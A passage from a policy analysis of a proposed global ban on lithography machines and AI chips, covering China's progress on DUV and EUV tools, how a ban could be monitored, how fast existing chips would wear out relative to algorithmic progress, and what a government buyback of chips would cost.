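Later reports have not changed the picture much. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) relays a Financial Times story that Yuliangsheng would finish 12 machines by the end of the year. Since Aishengna has absorbed Yuliangsheng's engineers, the two counts probably overlap. SMIC was testing the machines on simpler chips and still relied on ASML for production. The machines reportedly contain Zeiss lenses. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so the lenses may have come from the second-hand market, which would limit how far production could expand. In November, DIGITIMES's *China's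 lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reported SMEE's claim that it gets over 90% of the key components in its wafer-printing machines from Chinese suppliers. The claim probably refers mainly to dry machines, since SMEE's most advanced model in production is a dry one.

Other forecasters expect immersion machines sooner. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030. According to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*, analysts at the bank UBS expect high-volume production of immersion machines within two to five years and no viable EUV machine within ten. They studied patents on lasers and light sources and put China about where ASML was in 2004. Their immersion milestone is easier to reach than the June forecast's, which requires making "7 nm"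 chips on the machines. ASML shipped its first immersion machine in 2004 but didn't have one that could make such chips until 2015.

China's EUV work is at a much earlier stage. Reuters' *Beijing's secret project recruits ex-Western engineers to reverse-engineer EUV chips* (2025) reported that former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. The prototype, which fills nearly a whole factory floor, produces EUV light but had not made a working chip at the time of the report. StratNews Global's *China's 'Manhattan Project' Targets Semiconductors* describes precision optics as a major gap. Another gap is the power of the light source. James reports that one Chinese research group has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with roughly 600 watts in ASML's production machines.

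The Chinese government wants chips from the prototype by 2028, but people who know the project consider 2030 more realistic. ASML took ten years to get from its first full prototype, in 2010, to "5 nm" production at TSMC. If China also needs ten years from its first chips, it will reach "5 nm" production between 2038 and 2040, which agrees with the forecast.

### Why it is hard to copy a machine

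The US government suspects that an EUV machine is in China, but ASML denies it. If one is there, it would make rebuilding the machines faster. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick raised the suspicion with ASML executives in several meetings.

If the suspicion is correct, Chinese engineers could use the machine to print chips or as a model for copies. Based on the rough figures in the previous section, one EUV machine in a complete fab could print about 730,000 H100-sized dies a year, but it would soon break down without ASML's parts and engineers.

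An ASML machine would be less useful as a model for copying than one might expect. Gilli and colleagues think that engineers who took it apart would learn how many components work and why ASML arranged some of them as it did. They would still lack the unwritten knowledge of how to make the parts work together, which ASML built up through years of trial and error. The tolerances are often smaller than an atom, and a slight error in temperature, vibration or alignment can spoil the wafers. A team that copied 99.9% of the machine's 100,000 or more components perfectly would still have to find about 100 faulty ones.

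People who have already solved such problems therefore matter more than the hardware. In a 2021 survey cited by Low and colleagues, seven industry experts rated skilled people as China's main bottleneck in chipmaking equipment, about as important as money, blueprints and machines to inspect combined. The panel was small, but examples support its view. After joining SMIC, Liang Mong Song, a veteran of TSMC and Samsung, raised the yield of its "14 nm" chips from 3% to 95% in less than a year. A source told Reuters that the Shenzhen prototype would have been impossible without former ASML staff, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*.

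The Shenzhen laboratory is trying to spread this knowledge. According to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, about 100 young engineers there take apart and reassemble components on camera and earn bonuses for reproducing a part.

### A cheating government would need less

The June forecast is about commercial production, which means chips that a fab can make reliably and at a reasonable cost. A government that broke a worldwide ban would accept much worse. By the estimate used earlier, a good immersion machine can print the equivalent of about 125,000 H100s a year. Suppose a homemade one managed only a tenth of that:

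20 machines × 12,500 = 250,000 H100-equivalents a year

Aishengna hopes to build that many machines in 2027 alone. One year's output would be more than twice the hidden stock that the AI Futures Project thought might be decisive in a world without other AI chips.

Even machines that could make only "28 nm" chips would be useful for AI. Google's first TPU, from 2015, was a "28 nm" chip that did 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so about 22 of them match the peak speed of one H100. That TPU could run AI models but not train them, and a cluster of such chips would need a lot of electricity. But a designer who knew today's methods could make a better chip with the same process.

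The important date for a ban is therefore when China has a few dozen immersion machines that work at all. Based on the UBS forecast and Aishengna's plans, that could be as early as 2027 and is probably no later than 2031. A later ban would have to close a Chinese lithography industry as well as ASML and Nikon, and Chinese engineers would know how to start again. Supporters thus have a reason to want the ban soon, although even an early ban would require China to give up an industry it has spent more than twenty years trying to create.

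### What would be different under a worldwide ban

China has been learning to build lithography machines while other companies' machines are in use around the world. Its engineers can take apart ASML models, buy parts through intermediaries and test their own designs in working fabs. After a successful ban, most of that help would disappear. Inspectors would have collected the machines, Zeiss would have stopped making the optics, and a secret toolmaker would need a secret fab to test its machines. It would also have no customers to share the cost. ASML spent well over a decade on EUV before it could sell machines for commercial production, and it could afford this only because TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in it.

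These obstacles suggest that a country starting from nothing would take longer than China has. But the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and the United States already have the people who design the machines and their main parts, as well as the drawings and test equipment. If one of them left the agreement in its first few years, it could probably resume production much sooner than China could catch up. Governments would therefore have to dismantle the workshops that build the machines and store the drawings where no single country could get them.

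ASML can now keep its engineers by paying them well, but a ban would put thousands of them out of work at once, including many of its 10,000 support engineers. A government that wanted to cheat could then hire them more easily. Governments faced a similar danger after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded a centre in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. A similar programme for lithography engineers would cost little compared with compensating the chipmakers. The engineers' skills would fade as they moved into other work and retired, but that would take decades.

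How easily the machines could be rebuilt also depends on which ones are banned. A ban on immersion machines alone would leave factories making dry machines, which use lasers of the same 193 nm wavelength and many similar parts. ASML shipped its first dry machine of this kind in 1998 and its first immersion machine six years later. A company that made dry machines legally and knew that immersion worked could probably convert its designs in less than six years. Banning all DUV machines would remove this head start, but at the much higher cost described earlier. Closely inspecting the dry-machine factories, especially their lenses, would be a cheaper safeguard.

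A country that defected from the ban would also have more to gain than China does under export controls, where a new Chinese AI chip has to compete with millions of better ones from Nvidia. If the world's stock had shrunk from the 200 million H100-equivalents imagined in *AI 2040* to 2 million, a government making 250,000 a year would add an eighth of the world's total to its own supply annually. It would have less commercial reason to build chips than China has now, because it could not sell them openly, but its military and political reasons would be stronger and would grow as other countries' chips wore out.

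AI might help an effort to rebuild the machines. Low and colleagues point out that an EUV machine runs on millions of lines of code, which coding agents could already help write. Better simulations could replace some experiments, and automated laboratories could run the rest faster. Low and colleagues count the size of AI's effect among the largest uncertainties in their forecast.

A research halt would mean that anyone rebuilding the machines could get help only from AI models that existed when the halt began, which is another argument for starting early. Companies that run AI services could refuse requests to design lithography machines, but they could not control models whose weights people had already downloaded. Those models would probably help most with software and tracing faults, and might make up for some missing experience. They would help less with physical work such as polishing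 and coating mirrors, which takes months even at Zeiss.

### Watching suppliers and materials

Inspectors could not watch all 5,100 of ASML's suppliers, and most make parts with many other uses. A few products are more revealing:

| What to watch | Main producers today | Legal uses that would continue under an immersion ban |
|---|---|---|
| Projection optics | Zeiss, Nikon | Dry machines; telescopes and satellites need similar polishing skills |
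| 193 nm lasers | Cymer (part of ASML), Gigaphoton | Dry machines, eye surgery |
| Lasers for EUV light | TRUMPF | Related lasers cut metal |
| Photoresist | Mostly Japanese companies | Dry machines |

Optics look like the best component to monitor. Few companies can make them, and each set takes a long time to make and requires unusual polishing and measuring equipment. Inspectors could visit these companies without entering any other part of the economy. But the Zeiss lenses reported in Yuliangsheng's machines suggest that monitoring new production is not enough. Every lens from a retired machine would also have to be entered in the register and accounted for until it is destroyed.

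Light sources are harder to judge. Cymer and Gigaphoton dominate the market for DUV lasers, but Beijing RSLaser, which Huawei backs, has reportedly supplied sources for SMEE's older machines. Under an immersion ban, the same lasers would have a legal use in dry machines, so inspectors would have to check where each one went. EUV sources are more distinctive, and one alternative design from Tsinghua University would need a particle accelerator 100 to 150 metres in circumference, which would be difficult to hide.

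Photoresist looks like a strong control at first, since Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the types that DUV machines use. The quantities are small, though. If each coating took 3 millilitres, a fab that made 100,000 wafers a year with 40 layers each would use:

100,000 × 40 × 3 ml = 12,000 litres a year

That is little more than one barrel a week, which a smuggler could easily move. Photoresist usually spoils within about a year, so a secret fab could not run for long on a stockpile, but a determined government could set up a small chemical plant to make more. Controls on photoresist would slow a cheater down and might help reveal the cheating, but it would be unwise to rely on them for more than that.

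### Watching people

Controls on specialists would cover the most important ingredient in rebuilding the machines, but they would also intrude most on private life. Low and colleagues report that privacy laws already limit how far ASML can track its former staff, and that it can hardly enforce their contracts once they are in China. Huawei has tried to recruit ASML's engineers since at least 2020, according to heise, and some of those in China reportedly work under false names. Court judgments do not help much either. ASML won $845 million from a former engineer in 2019, but he declared bankruptcy and later resumed his work in Beijing with state support, according to TechSpot.

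Under a mild system, governments would ask former lithography engineers to report new jobs and long stays abroad, and would make their pensions depend on honest reporting. A stricter system would forbid them to work for foreign toolmakers. The United States did something like this in October 2022, when it barred American citizens and residents from helping certain advanced Chinese fabs without a licence. The strictest system would monitor the engineers' travel and messages for the rest of their careers, although nearly all of them would have done nothing wrong. Huawei has aimed its recruitment mainly at ASML's Chinese employees, so officials would be tempted to watch people of Chinese origin more closely. That would be unfair, and it could push some of them towards the recruiters.

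The mild system is probably worth having, since it would cover perhaps tens of thousands of people and compensate them. It would miss anyone who left under a false name with a government's help. Inspectors would then have to notice the project they joined, and the record of detecting such projects is mixed. Aishengna was nearly three years old and had registered capital of about $1 billion when Reuters named it. Work on the Shenzhen prototype had gone on for about six years and involved thousands of engineers before the public heard of it, though intelligence agencies may have known sooner.

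If a cheating country needed ten years to build its machines and other countries found out after three to six, they would have at least four years to respond. A country with experienced engineers and hidden lenses might need only four or five years, and could be making chips before anyone noticed.

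## Letting the existing AI chips wear out

Even if nobody rebuilt the machines, the AI chips made before the ban would still exist. The commenter who proposed the ban expected this stock to shrink as chips failed and owners could no longer replace them. It would shrink, but probably over decades, and better algorithms could make up for the lost chips much faster than the chips disappeared.

### How many chips there are and who owns them

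By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If data centres take three months to install chips, the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was running by then, and if they take six, about 12 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips into H100-equivalents by dividing their peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's seventh-generation TPU, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

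The stock tripled during 2025, which means that about 13.3 million of the 20 million were less than a year old. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace held to the end of 2026, the total would be:

20 million + 2.5 × 13.3 million ≈ 53 million H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a growth rate of 2.6 times a year for total capacity, which leads to almost the same result. The calculations below use 50 million. The true number could be a third lower or 50% higher, since most of Epoch AI's ranges are about that wide. The count leaves out gaming cards and includes chips that have already been retired, though there cannot be many of those because the stock is so young.

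Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone had about a quarter. The best-known AI developers mostly rent their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million.

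About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If chips failed at the same rate everywhere, the United States would still have about seven times as much computing power as China after twenty years. China's share is uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

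### Why chips leave use

Some AI chips break. Besides the processor and its memory, a data-centre GPU module holds dozens of small parts that convert and smooth the power supply. Each time the module heats and cools, its materials expand and contract by different amounts, which strains the joints between them. Memory cells stop holding data, power parts burn out or dry up, and over many years the current wears away the processor's thinnest wires.

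Owners also retire chips that still work, because newer ones are better. Electricity alone is seldom the reason. An A100 draws up to 400 watts, and the server and cooling around it roughly double that. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year of constant use costs:

0.8 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.07 ≈ $490

If the owner could rent it out for $1 an hour, it would earn that back in three weeks. But the power and space in a data centre are fixed, and Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100. An owner with no spare power can therefore about triple the building's output by replacing working A100s with B200s.

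Past retirement ages are a poor guide to how long AI chips would last under a ban on chipmaking machines, because the ban would end the supply of better chips that led owners to replace their old ones. Microsoft's cloud service withdrew its servers with K80 GPUs in 2023 and those with V100s in 2025, in each case after roughly seven years. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it.

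### What the failure records show

The most quoted failure data come from Meta, which in 2024 described 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Something unexpected interrupted the run 419 times, or about once every three hours. Meta attributed 148 of the interruptions to faulty GPUs and another 72 to their high-bandwidth memory. Scaled up to a year:

(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 9%

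This 9%, often treated as the rate at which AI chips die, is more likely an upper limit for that cluster, because Meta counted interruptions rather than discarded chips. Restarting a GPU clears some faults, and technicians can fix others by reseating the module in its server. The cluster was also new, and electronics tend to fail more often in their first months, when hidden defects show up. They also tend to fail more often in old age, which 54 days of data can't measure.

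Later data show more clearly that a fault does not always mean the loss of a chip. Kokolis and colleagues at Meta studied two research clusters with a total of about 24,000 A100s over eleven months. One cluster had 6.5 hardware faults per thousand server-days and the other had 2.3. With eight GPUs in each server, that comes to about 0.30 and 0.11 faults per GPU per year. Technicians repaired most servers and returned them to work. If every fault had destroyed a GPU, the worse cluster would have lost more than a quarter of its chips each year. A small group of bad machines, which Meta called lemons, caused a disproportionate share of the trouble. ByteDance reported in 2025 that a three-month training job on 9,600 GPUs lost only about 3% of its time to faults and restarts.

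Newer chips can be more fragile than old ones in some parts and more robust in others. Cui and colleagues (2025) compared A100s and H100s in Delta, an academic supercomputer in Illinois, using two and a half years of error logs. Memory errors occurred 3.2 times as often per GPU in the H100s, but several other critical parts of the H100 were more reliable. The memory result is a bad sign for longevity, since memory is one of the hardest parts to replace.

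The best record of GPUs over a full working life comes from an older machine, the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which ran 18,688 Nvidia GPUs for nearly seven years. Ostrouchov and colleagues (2020) analysed more than 100,000 GPU-years of its history. The laboratory had to rework the GPU assemblies twice and their circuit boards once, which shows that faults in a part much cheaper than the processor can disable thousands of GPUs. How long a GPU lasted depended strongly on how well its position in the cabinet was cooled, so owners under a ban could make their chips last longer by cooling them better.

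Whether a fault is permanent would also depend on which spare parts fabs could still make. Under an immersion ban the position would be roughly this:

| What fails | Usual remedy | Spare parts under an immersion ban |
|---|---|---|
| Software or driver | Restart | None needed |
| Fan, cable or power supply | Swap the part | Still in production |
| Power parts on the GPU module | Solder on new ones | Mostly still in production |
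| Server processor or network chip | Swap the part | Only from stores and scrapped servers |
| High-bandwidth memory | Switch off bad cells, or replace the module | Only from stores and scrapped modules |
| GPU processor | Replace the module | Only from stores and scrapped modules |

Nobody has published a rate of permanent loss for a large modern fleet. Since most recorded faults are repairable, a loss of a few percent a year seems likely for the first several years, rising as the chips age. The rest of this section also uses 9% and 20%, to show what happens if that guess is too low.

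### The argument over depreciation

Investors spent much of 2025 and 2026 arguing about a related number, the years over which companies should spread the cost of AI chips in their accounts. In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, accused large technology companies of inflating their profits by assuming a useful life of five or six years. He thought it was two to three, and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers' assumption of four to six years matched experience and that A100 chips from 2020 were still running at high utilisation. In January 2025 Amazon had shortened the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta had lengthened its own to five and a half.

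Burry's figure is for how long a chip earns enough to justify its price while Nvidia brings out a better one every year. Supporters of a ban sometimes cite it as good news, but even if he is right, the same chips could still run for ten years if no better ones came out.

Epoch AI reports that the price of an hour of GPU time rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, whereas a chip near the end of its useful life should have been getting cheaper. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens, the units of text that AI models process, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. A Google executive said in late 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were fully in use. Epoch AI's own estimates assume that chips typically last three to six years, which is reasonable for a booming market but probably too short for a ban.

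### How fast the stock would shrink

If a fraction f of the chips is lost for good each year and nobody makes new ones, a stock of N chips shrinks after t years to:

N × (1 − f)^t

| Yearly loss | Time to halve | Left of 50 million after 10 years | Left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 30 million | 18 million |
| 9% | 7.4 years | 19 million | 8 million |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 5 million | 0.6 million |

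One reader of *AI 2040* expected most hidden chips to fail within about five years, which implies a loss of at least 13% a year. That rate is possible for a secret project with poor cooling and no spare parts, but high for a well-run data centre.

The growth of the stock of AI chips before a ban matters more than any plausible failure rate. The stock is currently growing by a factor of about 2.6 each year. If 9% of it were lost each year after a ban, undoing one year of that growth would take about ten years, because 0.91^10 is about 1/2.6.

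The formula assumes that chips of every age fail equally often. At the other extreme, suppose that every chip worked for exactly six years and then failed, and that sales stopped at the end of 2026. Nearly two thirds of the stock would be less than a year old at that point, so it would still be working at the end of 2031. All of it would have failed a year later. Actual losses should fall between these two cases, starting small and growing after perhaps eight or ten years. A ban that depended on chips wearing out would therefore give the least protection in its early years, when the research halt would also be new.

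### What owners could do to keep chips running

Scarcity would make every chip more valuable, so owners would take better care of them. Owners would also have a reserve, since several million H100-equivalents are always waiting to be installed. They could also salvage parts from failed modules and servers, which works well when a company has tens of thousands of identical machines.

China already has a repair trade of this kind, because export controls stop its companies from replacing chips through ordinary channels. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen repaired banned Nvidia GPUs. One firm handled up to 500 a month and typically charged around a tenth of the original price. The trade would grow quickly if nobody anywhere could buy new GPUs.

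Running chips more slowly would also help extend their life. A chip's power use rises faster than its speed, because higher speeds also need a higher voltage. A small cut in speed can therefore reduce heat by a larger proportion, and the history of the Titan supercomputer suggests that cooler GPUs last longer. Existing models would answer somewhat more slowly, which most users would accept. Owners could also switch off some of their chips and keep them in dry storage for later.

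Other equipment could fail before the AI chips do. A GPU is useless without the server processors and network chips around it, and fabs make the fast versions of these with machines that an immersion ban would also remove. Large training runs would suffer most because they need thousands of chips connected at high speed. Owners might become unable to train big models some years before they became unable to run them on a few chips at a time. Supporters of a halt would welcome that order, but no one has studied how likely it is.

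The Montreal Protocol shows how long a stock can outlast a production ban. The treaty, signed in 1987, phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Rich countries stopped making halons, which put out fires, at the start of 1994, and they ended most production of CFCs, used in refrigerators and foams, two years later. Owners could keep the equipment they had, and trade in recycled chemicals remained legal. Armed forces and airlines built up reserves of halon, and in 2018 a technical committee of the treaty estimated that the supply for civil aircraft would run out between 2032 and 2054, 38 to 60 years after production ended in rich countries. Old refrigerators and foams are still leaking CFCs. Lickley and colleagues calculated in 2020 that if those leaks were stopped, the ozone hole could recover about six years sooner.

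Chips wear out with use, while halon barely degrades in a sealed cylinder, so existing AI chips should disappear sooner than the halon left over after the Montreal Protocol phased out its production. But the damage a tonne of leftover halon could do didn't grow over time, whereas researchers could find ways to get three times as much AI capability from the same chips every year.

### Why better algorithms would outrun attrition

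Algorithmic progress has much the same effect as adding chips. If better methods make each chip go a times as far every year, the effective computing power of the stock after t years is:

N × [a × (1 − f)]^t

The effective computing power of the remaining chips falls only if a × (1 − f) is below 1, where a is the factor by which algorithms improve each year and f is the fraction of chips that fail each year. If 9% of chips fail each year, a has to stay below 1/0.91, or about 1.10, so algorithmic improvement of about 10% a year would be enough to offset the losses.

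Measured progress is much faster than that. The threefold figure used earlier is based on Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level halves about every eight months. Their range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly factors between 1.8 and 5.3. If a is 3 and 9% of chips are lost each year, the effective stock would multiply by 2.73 each year even as the number of chips fell. After ten years it would be more than 20,000 times larger.

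Price data point to even faster improvement. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, prices at a given performance are dropping faster for AI than they did for any other transformative technology. However, these are the wrong figures for assessing a halt, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper and suppliers compete, and because the figures cover running models rather than training them.

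There is a case that the real rate is lower than three. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested important innovations from 2012 to 2023 on small models and searched the literature for the rest. They could explain an improvement of less than 100 times over those eleven years, compared with the 22,000 times implied by earlier estimates. Most of the gap came from methods such as the transformer whose advantage grows with the amount of computation. On small models, progress was much slower than people had thought. A factor of 100 over eleven years is about 1.5 a year:

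100^(1/11) ≈ 1.52

This result is encouraging for a ban, because methods that work best at large scale would help less with fewer chips. But 1.5 is still far above 1.10, and even the pessimistic loss rate of 20% would allow only 1.25.

Small experiments can also progress quickly. In mid-2024 hobbyists began competing to train a small language model to a set standard on eight H100s. Within a year they had cut the training time from 45 minutes to about three. Many of their tricks suit only that model, so this was not a fifteenfold advance in AI overall. Still, it shows that people can do a good deal of research on eight chips, and researchers could still find eight after any realistic amount of attrition.

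A lithography ban without a research halt would thus lose ground every year. The halt would have to be very effective, too. The table shows how much of today's progress it would have to prevent for the effective stock to shrink at all, taking today's rate as threefold:

| Yearly loss of chips | Highest yearly factor for algorithms | Share of today's progress the halt must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 95% |
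| 9% | 1.10 | 91% |
| 20% | 1.25 | 80% |

An earlier section supposed that a halt might slow algorithmic progress to a tenth of its usual pace, or a factor of about 1.12 a year. If 9% of computing capacity were lost each year, effective computing power would still grow by 1.6% a year. At a twentieth of the usual pace, it would fall by about 4% a year. The research halt also depends on the ban. Without the ban, the stock of chips could keep growing and offset the slowdown in research, whereas with it, slowing research enough would reduce effective computing power.

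Algorithmic progress depends on the number of chips, because researchers need chips for their experiments. These calculations leave that out. The main question in estimating the delay is how much researchers need those chips.

### How much delay a stop would bring

In early 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced plans for a moratorium on new AI data centres in the United States, and people who forecast AI progress discussed online what stopping the growth of computing power would achieve. One of them simulated such a stop using the AI Futures Project's model of AI development, the AI Futures Model. It forecasts when an "automated coder", an AI that can do all the programming at a leading AI company, will arrive and how long after that superintelligence will follow.

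| Computing power stops growing | Automated coder | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| At the start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |
| At the start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

Stopping in 2027 delays the automated coder by about nine years, but stopping in 2029 delays it by only about one. The later stop achieves less because it doesn't remove existing chips, and by 2029 companies would have several times as many as in 2027. They would also have done most of the necessary research, so they could build the automated coder with the chips they had.

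The forecaster also reconstructed the result by hand. The model assumes that ten times as much computing power for experiments makes research about 2.5 times as productive. Such computing power grows two- to threefold a year, which speeds up research by a factor of 1.3 to 1.55 annually. Growth in the human workforce adds only a factor of 1.1 to 1.2, and for simplicity the calculation leaves out automated programmers. Taking 1.4 and 1.15 as typical values, the share of the growth that comes from computing power is:

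log 1.4 / (log 1.4 + log 1.15) ≈ 70%

Without new chips, research effort would grow at about 30% of its normal rate. This would slow algorithmic progress gradually, and over the first twelve years algorithms would improve at roughly half their normal speed. Developers would also lose the gains from larger training runs, and the two effects together would make progress about four times slower. Another participant had already guessed a fourfold slowdown, because they thought about half of algorithmic progress depends on growing computing power. A more sceptical participant expected a stop in chip production to stretch the timeline by only 1.3 to 3 times.

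The agreement on a factor of four is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model's key values come from interviews and surveys of researchers, who share many intuitions. The exercise is also too pessimistic about the proposal, since it keeps the number of chips fixed, while a ban would let it fall, and it lets research continue, which the proposal would not.

The nine-year figure is now hard to reach, because the stock of chips is still growing in December 2026, weeks before the start of 2027. A lithography ban would also take effect slowly, since fabs need up to six months to finish their wafers and data centres need more time to install the chips. Even if governments agreed on a ban during 2027, growth would probably continue into 2028 unless they closed the fabs immediately. That outcome is closer to the less useful row of the table.

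An automated coder may also arrive sooner than expected. By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project thought the leading companies were near the point where AI does much of the work of improving AI, and Stewart reports that spending on AI coding inside OpenAI is rising sharply. If an automated coder arrives before 2030, a stop in 2028 might come too late to delay it, though it could still slow the steps that follow. For a ban agreed now, most of the delay would have to come from the research halt.

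### Whether the world already has enough chips

Critics of hardware limits go further and say that the existing chips are already enough to build superintelligence. The arithmetic is on their side as far as today's models are concerned. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26:

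5 × 10^26 / (3.4 × 10^19) ≈ 15 million chip-days

A stock of 50 million H100-equivalents could do that much work in seven hours if all the chips worked together. OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, could do it alone in about two weeks. It had reached just over a million H100-equivalents by late 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues sets a much lower limit of 10^24 operations, which 80 H100s would pass within a year.

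Some supporters of a halt accept a stronger version of the point. One participant in the discussion thought it was probably possible in principle to train a superintelligence on a laptop. This person still argued that governments would be foolish not to control data centres and powerful GPUs, because doing so can slow AI for as long as training remains as absurdly inefficient as it is today.

Another reply is that researchers could surely make a superintelligence run in a single data centre if they had ten years to study a working one, but that discovering one there would be far harder. The person who made this argument believed that current language models lack some part of intelligence and that this gap narrows only as models get larger, so researchers without growing computing power would have little to guide them. This is a minority view, as its author admitted. The weaker claim that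 discovery takes many experiments besides the final training run is easier to defend. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent most of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments rather than final training runs.

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* answers the objection about the large stock of existing chips by relying on inspectors to monitor it. As long as a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips to train, governments should be able to find every data centre large enough and check what it is doing. Hiding one is difficult even inside a mountain, because 10,000 advanced chips running on diesel generators would need about one tanker of fuel a day. But the essay also warns that better algorithms would keep reducing the number of chips needed, so inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller data centres.

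None of these replies depends on chips wearing out, and attrition adds little to them for a long time. Repeating the Grok 4 training run over a year would take about 40,000 H100s. If 9% of chips were lost each year, a stock of 50 million would take about 75 years to shrink to that number. At 20% a year, it would take about 32 years. Reaching it in ten years would require losing half of the remaining chips every year, which would happen only if governments deliberately took them out of use.

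## Buying back or collecting AI chips

Governments could buy back or collect AI chips much faster than the chips would wear out, because five American companies own most of them. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips, so payments for those would go to cloud companies. The remaining chips belong to smaller cloud firms, Chinese companies, universities and unidentified owners. Governments would need different terms for a company like Google than for a small holder of smuggled chips, such as a workshop in Shenzhen with forty GPUs.

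### Setting the terms

The purchase would have to be compulsory for the large owners. If it were voluntary, each company would want its rivals to sell first, because every chip that left the market would make the remaining ones more profitable. The US government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for a public purpose in return for payment. Scher and colleagues suggest using it to move chips into monitored sites, and it would work for a purchase too. Courts normally award the property's market value, not the profits its owner had hoped to make.

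Owners of undeclared chips need an amnesty as well as a payment, because a company that bought smuggled GPUs will not hand them in if doing so exposes it to prosecution. The amnesty could cover how the owner got the chips and expire on a fixed day, after which keeping them would be a crime. One supporter of dismantling the chip industry proposed paying a premium for unrecorded chips. This would invite fraud, because a company could remove chips from its books and have someone else hand them in. Governments could refuse the premium for any chip whose serial number was recorded in a declared data centre before the announcement.

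Gaming cards need different buyback terms. Nvidia's RTX 4090, which launched at $1,600, has about a third of the H100's speed on 16-bit numbers. At $20,000 per H100-equivalent, governments would pay about $6,700 per card, and people would buy cards just to sell them. At the launch price, a million cards would cost only $1.6 billion and remove about 335,000 H100-equivalents. The cards would be harder to find than to pay for, because they are in people's homes. But scattered cards are very hard to train on together, so a voluntary trade-in is probably enough, and only owners of large collections would need to be compelled.

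Governments would also have to choose between destroying the chips and storing them under supervision. Storage would keep them available for science or for a later restart of AI development, which would make an agreement easier to sign. But a government that seized the warehouse could have the chips running again within months. Chips set aside for scientific simulation could still train AI just as well, so inspectors would have to monitor them for as long as they lasted. Destroying most of the chips makes more sense, though governments could perhaps keep a small supervised reserve for research.

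### What the chips would cost

Epoch AI estimates that an H100 or its successor, the H200, sold for $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025. The newer GB200 cost $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU and the GB300 $38,000 to $49,000. Both do roughly 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so they cost about $13,000 to $20,000 per H100-equivalent. Taking $20,000 as a round and slightly generous average for the stock of about 50 million:

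50 million × $20,000 = $1 trillion

For comparison, Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is up to about $740 billion, some of it for buildings and equipment unrelated to AI.

The supporter who suggested a premium gave no figure for it, so the table below uses several. It assumes that 5% of the stock is missing from the records, roughly the share that could not be traced in a study discussed below.

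| What governments pay | Total cost | Years of the four companies' capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| Market value for every chip | $1.0 trillion | 1.4 |
| Market value, and double for unrecorded chips | $1.05 trillion | 1.4 |
| 50% above market value for every chip | $1.5 trillion | 2.0 |
| Double market value for every chip | $2.0 trillion | 2.7 |

Paying a premium only for unrecorded chips would cost little, but paying it to every owner would double the bill. Because the size of the stock is uncertain, its market value could be anywhere from about $670 billion to $1.5 trillion. Governments might also have to buy the servers. Public listings put H100 servers at around $35,000 per GPU, according to Epoch AI, compared with about $25,000 for the chip alone.

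If each country paid for the chips on its own territory, the United States, with about 72% of the computing power, would pay about $720 billion. That is a huge sum for hardware that the government would then shred, but a rich country could afford it, and it is less than the United States spends on its armed forces in a year.

### How the programme could raise its own price

These figures use prices from a market in which better chips come out every year. A production ban would end that, and the remaining chips would become more valuable. Suppose a chip earns its owner $10,000 in its first year after costs. In an ordinary market its earnings might fall by 30% a year, in line with the price of computing power, and the owner might scrap it after six years. After a production ban it might earn the same amount every year for ten years:

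ordinary market: $10,000 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + 0.7⁴ + 0.7⁵) ≈ $29,000

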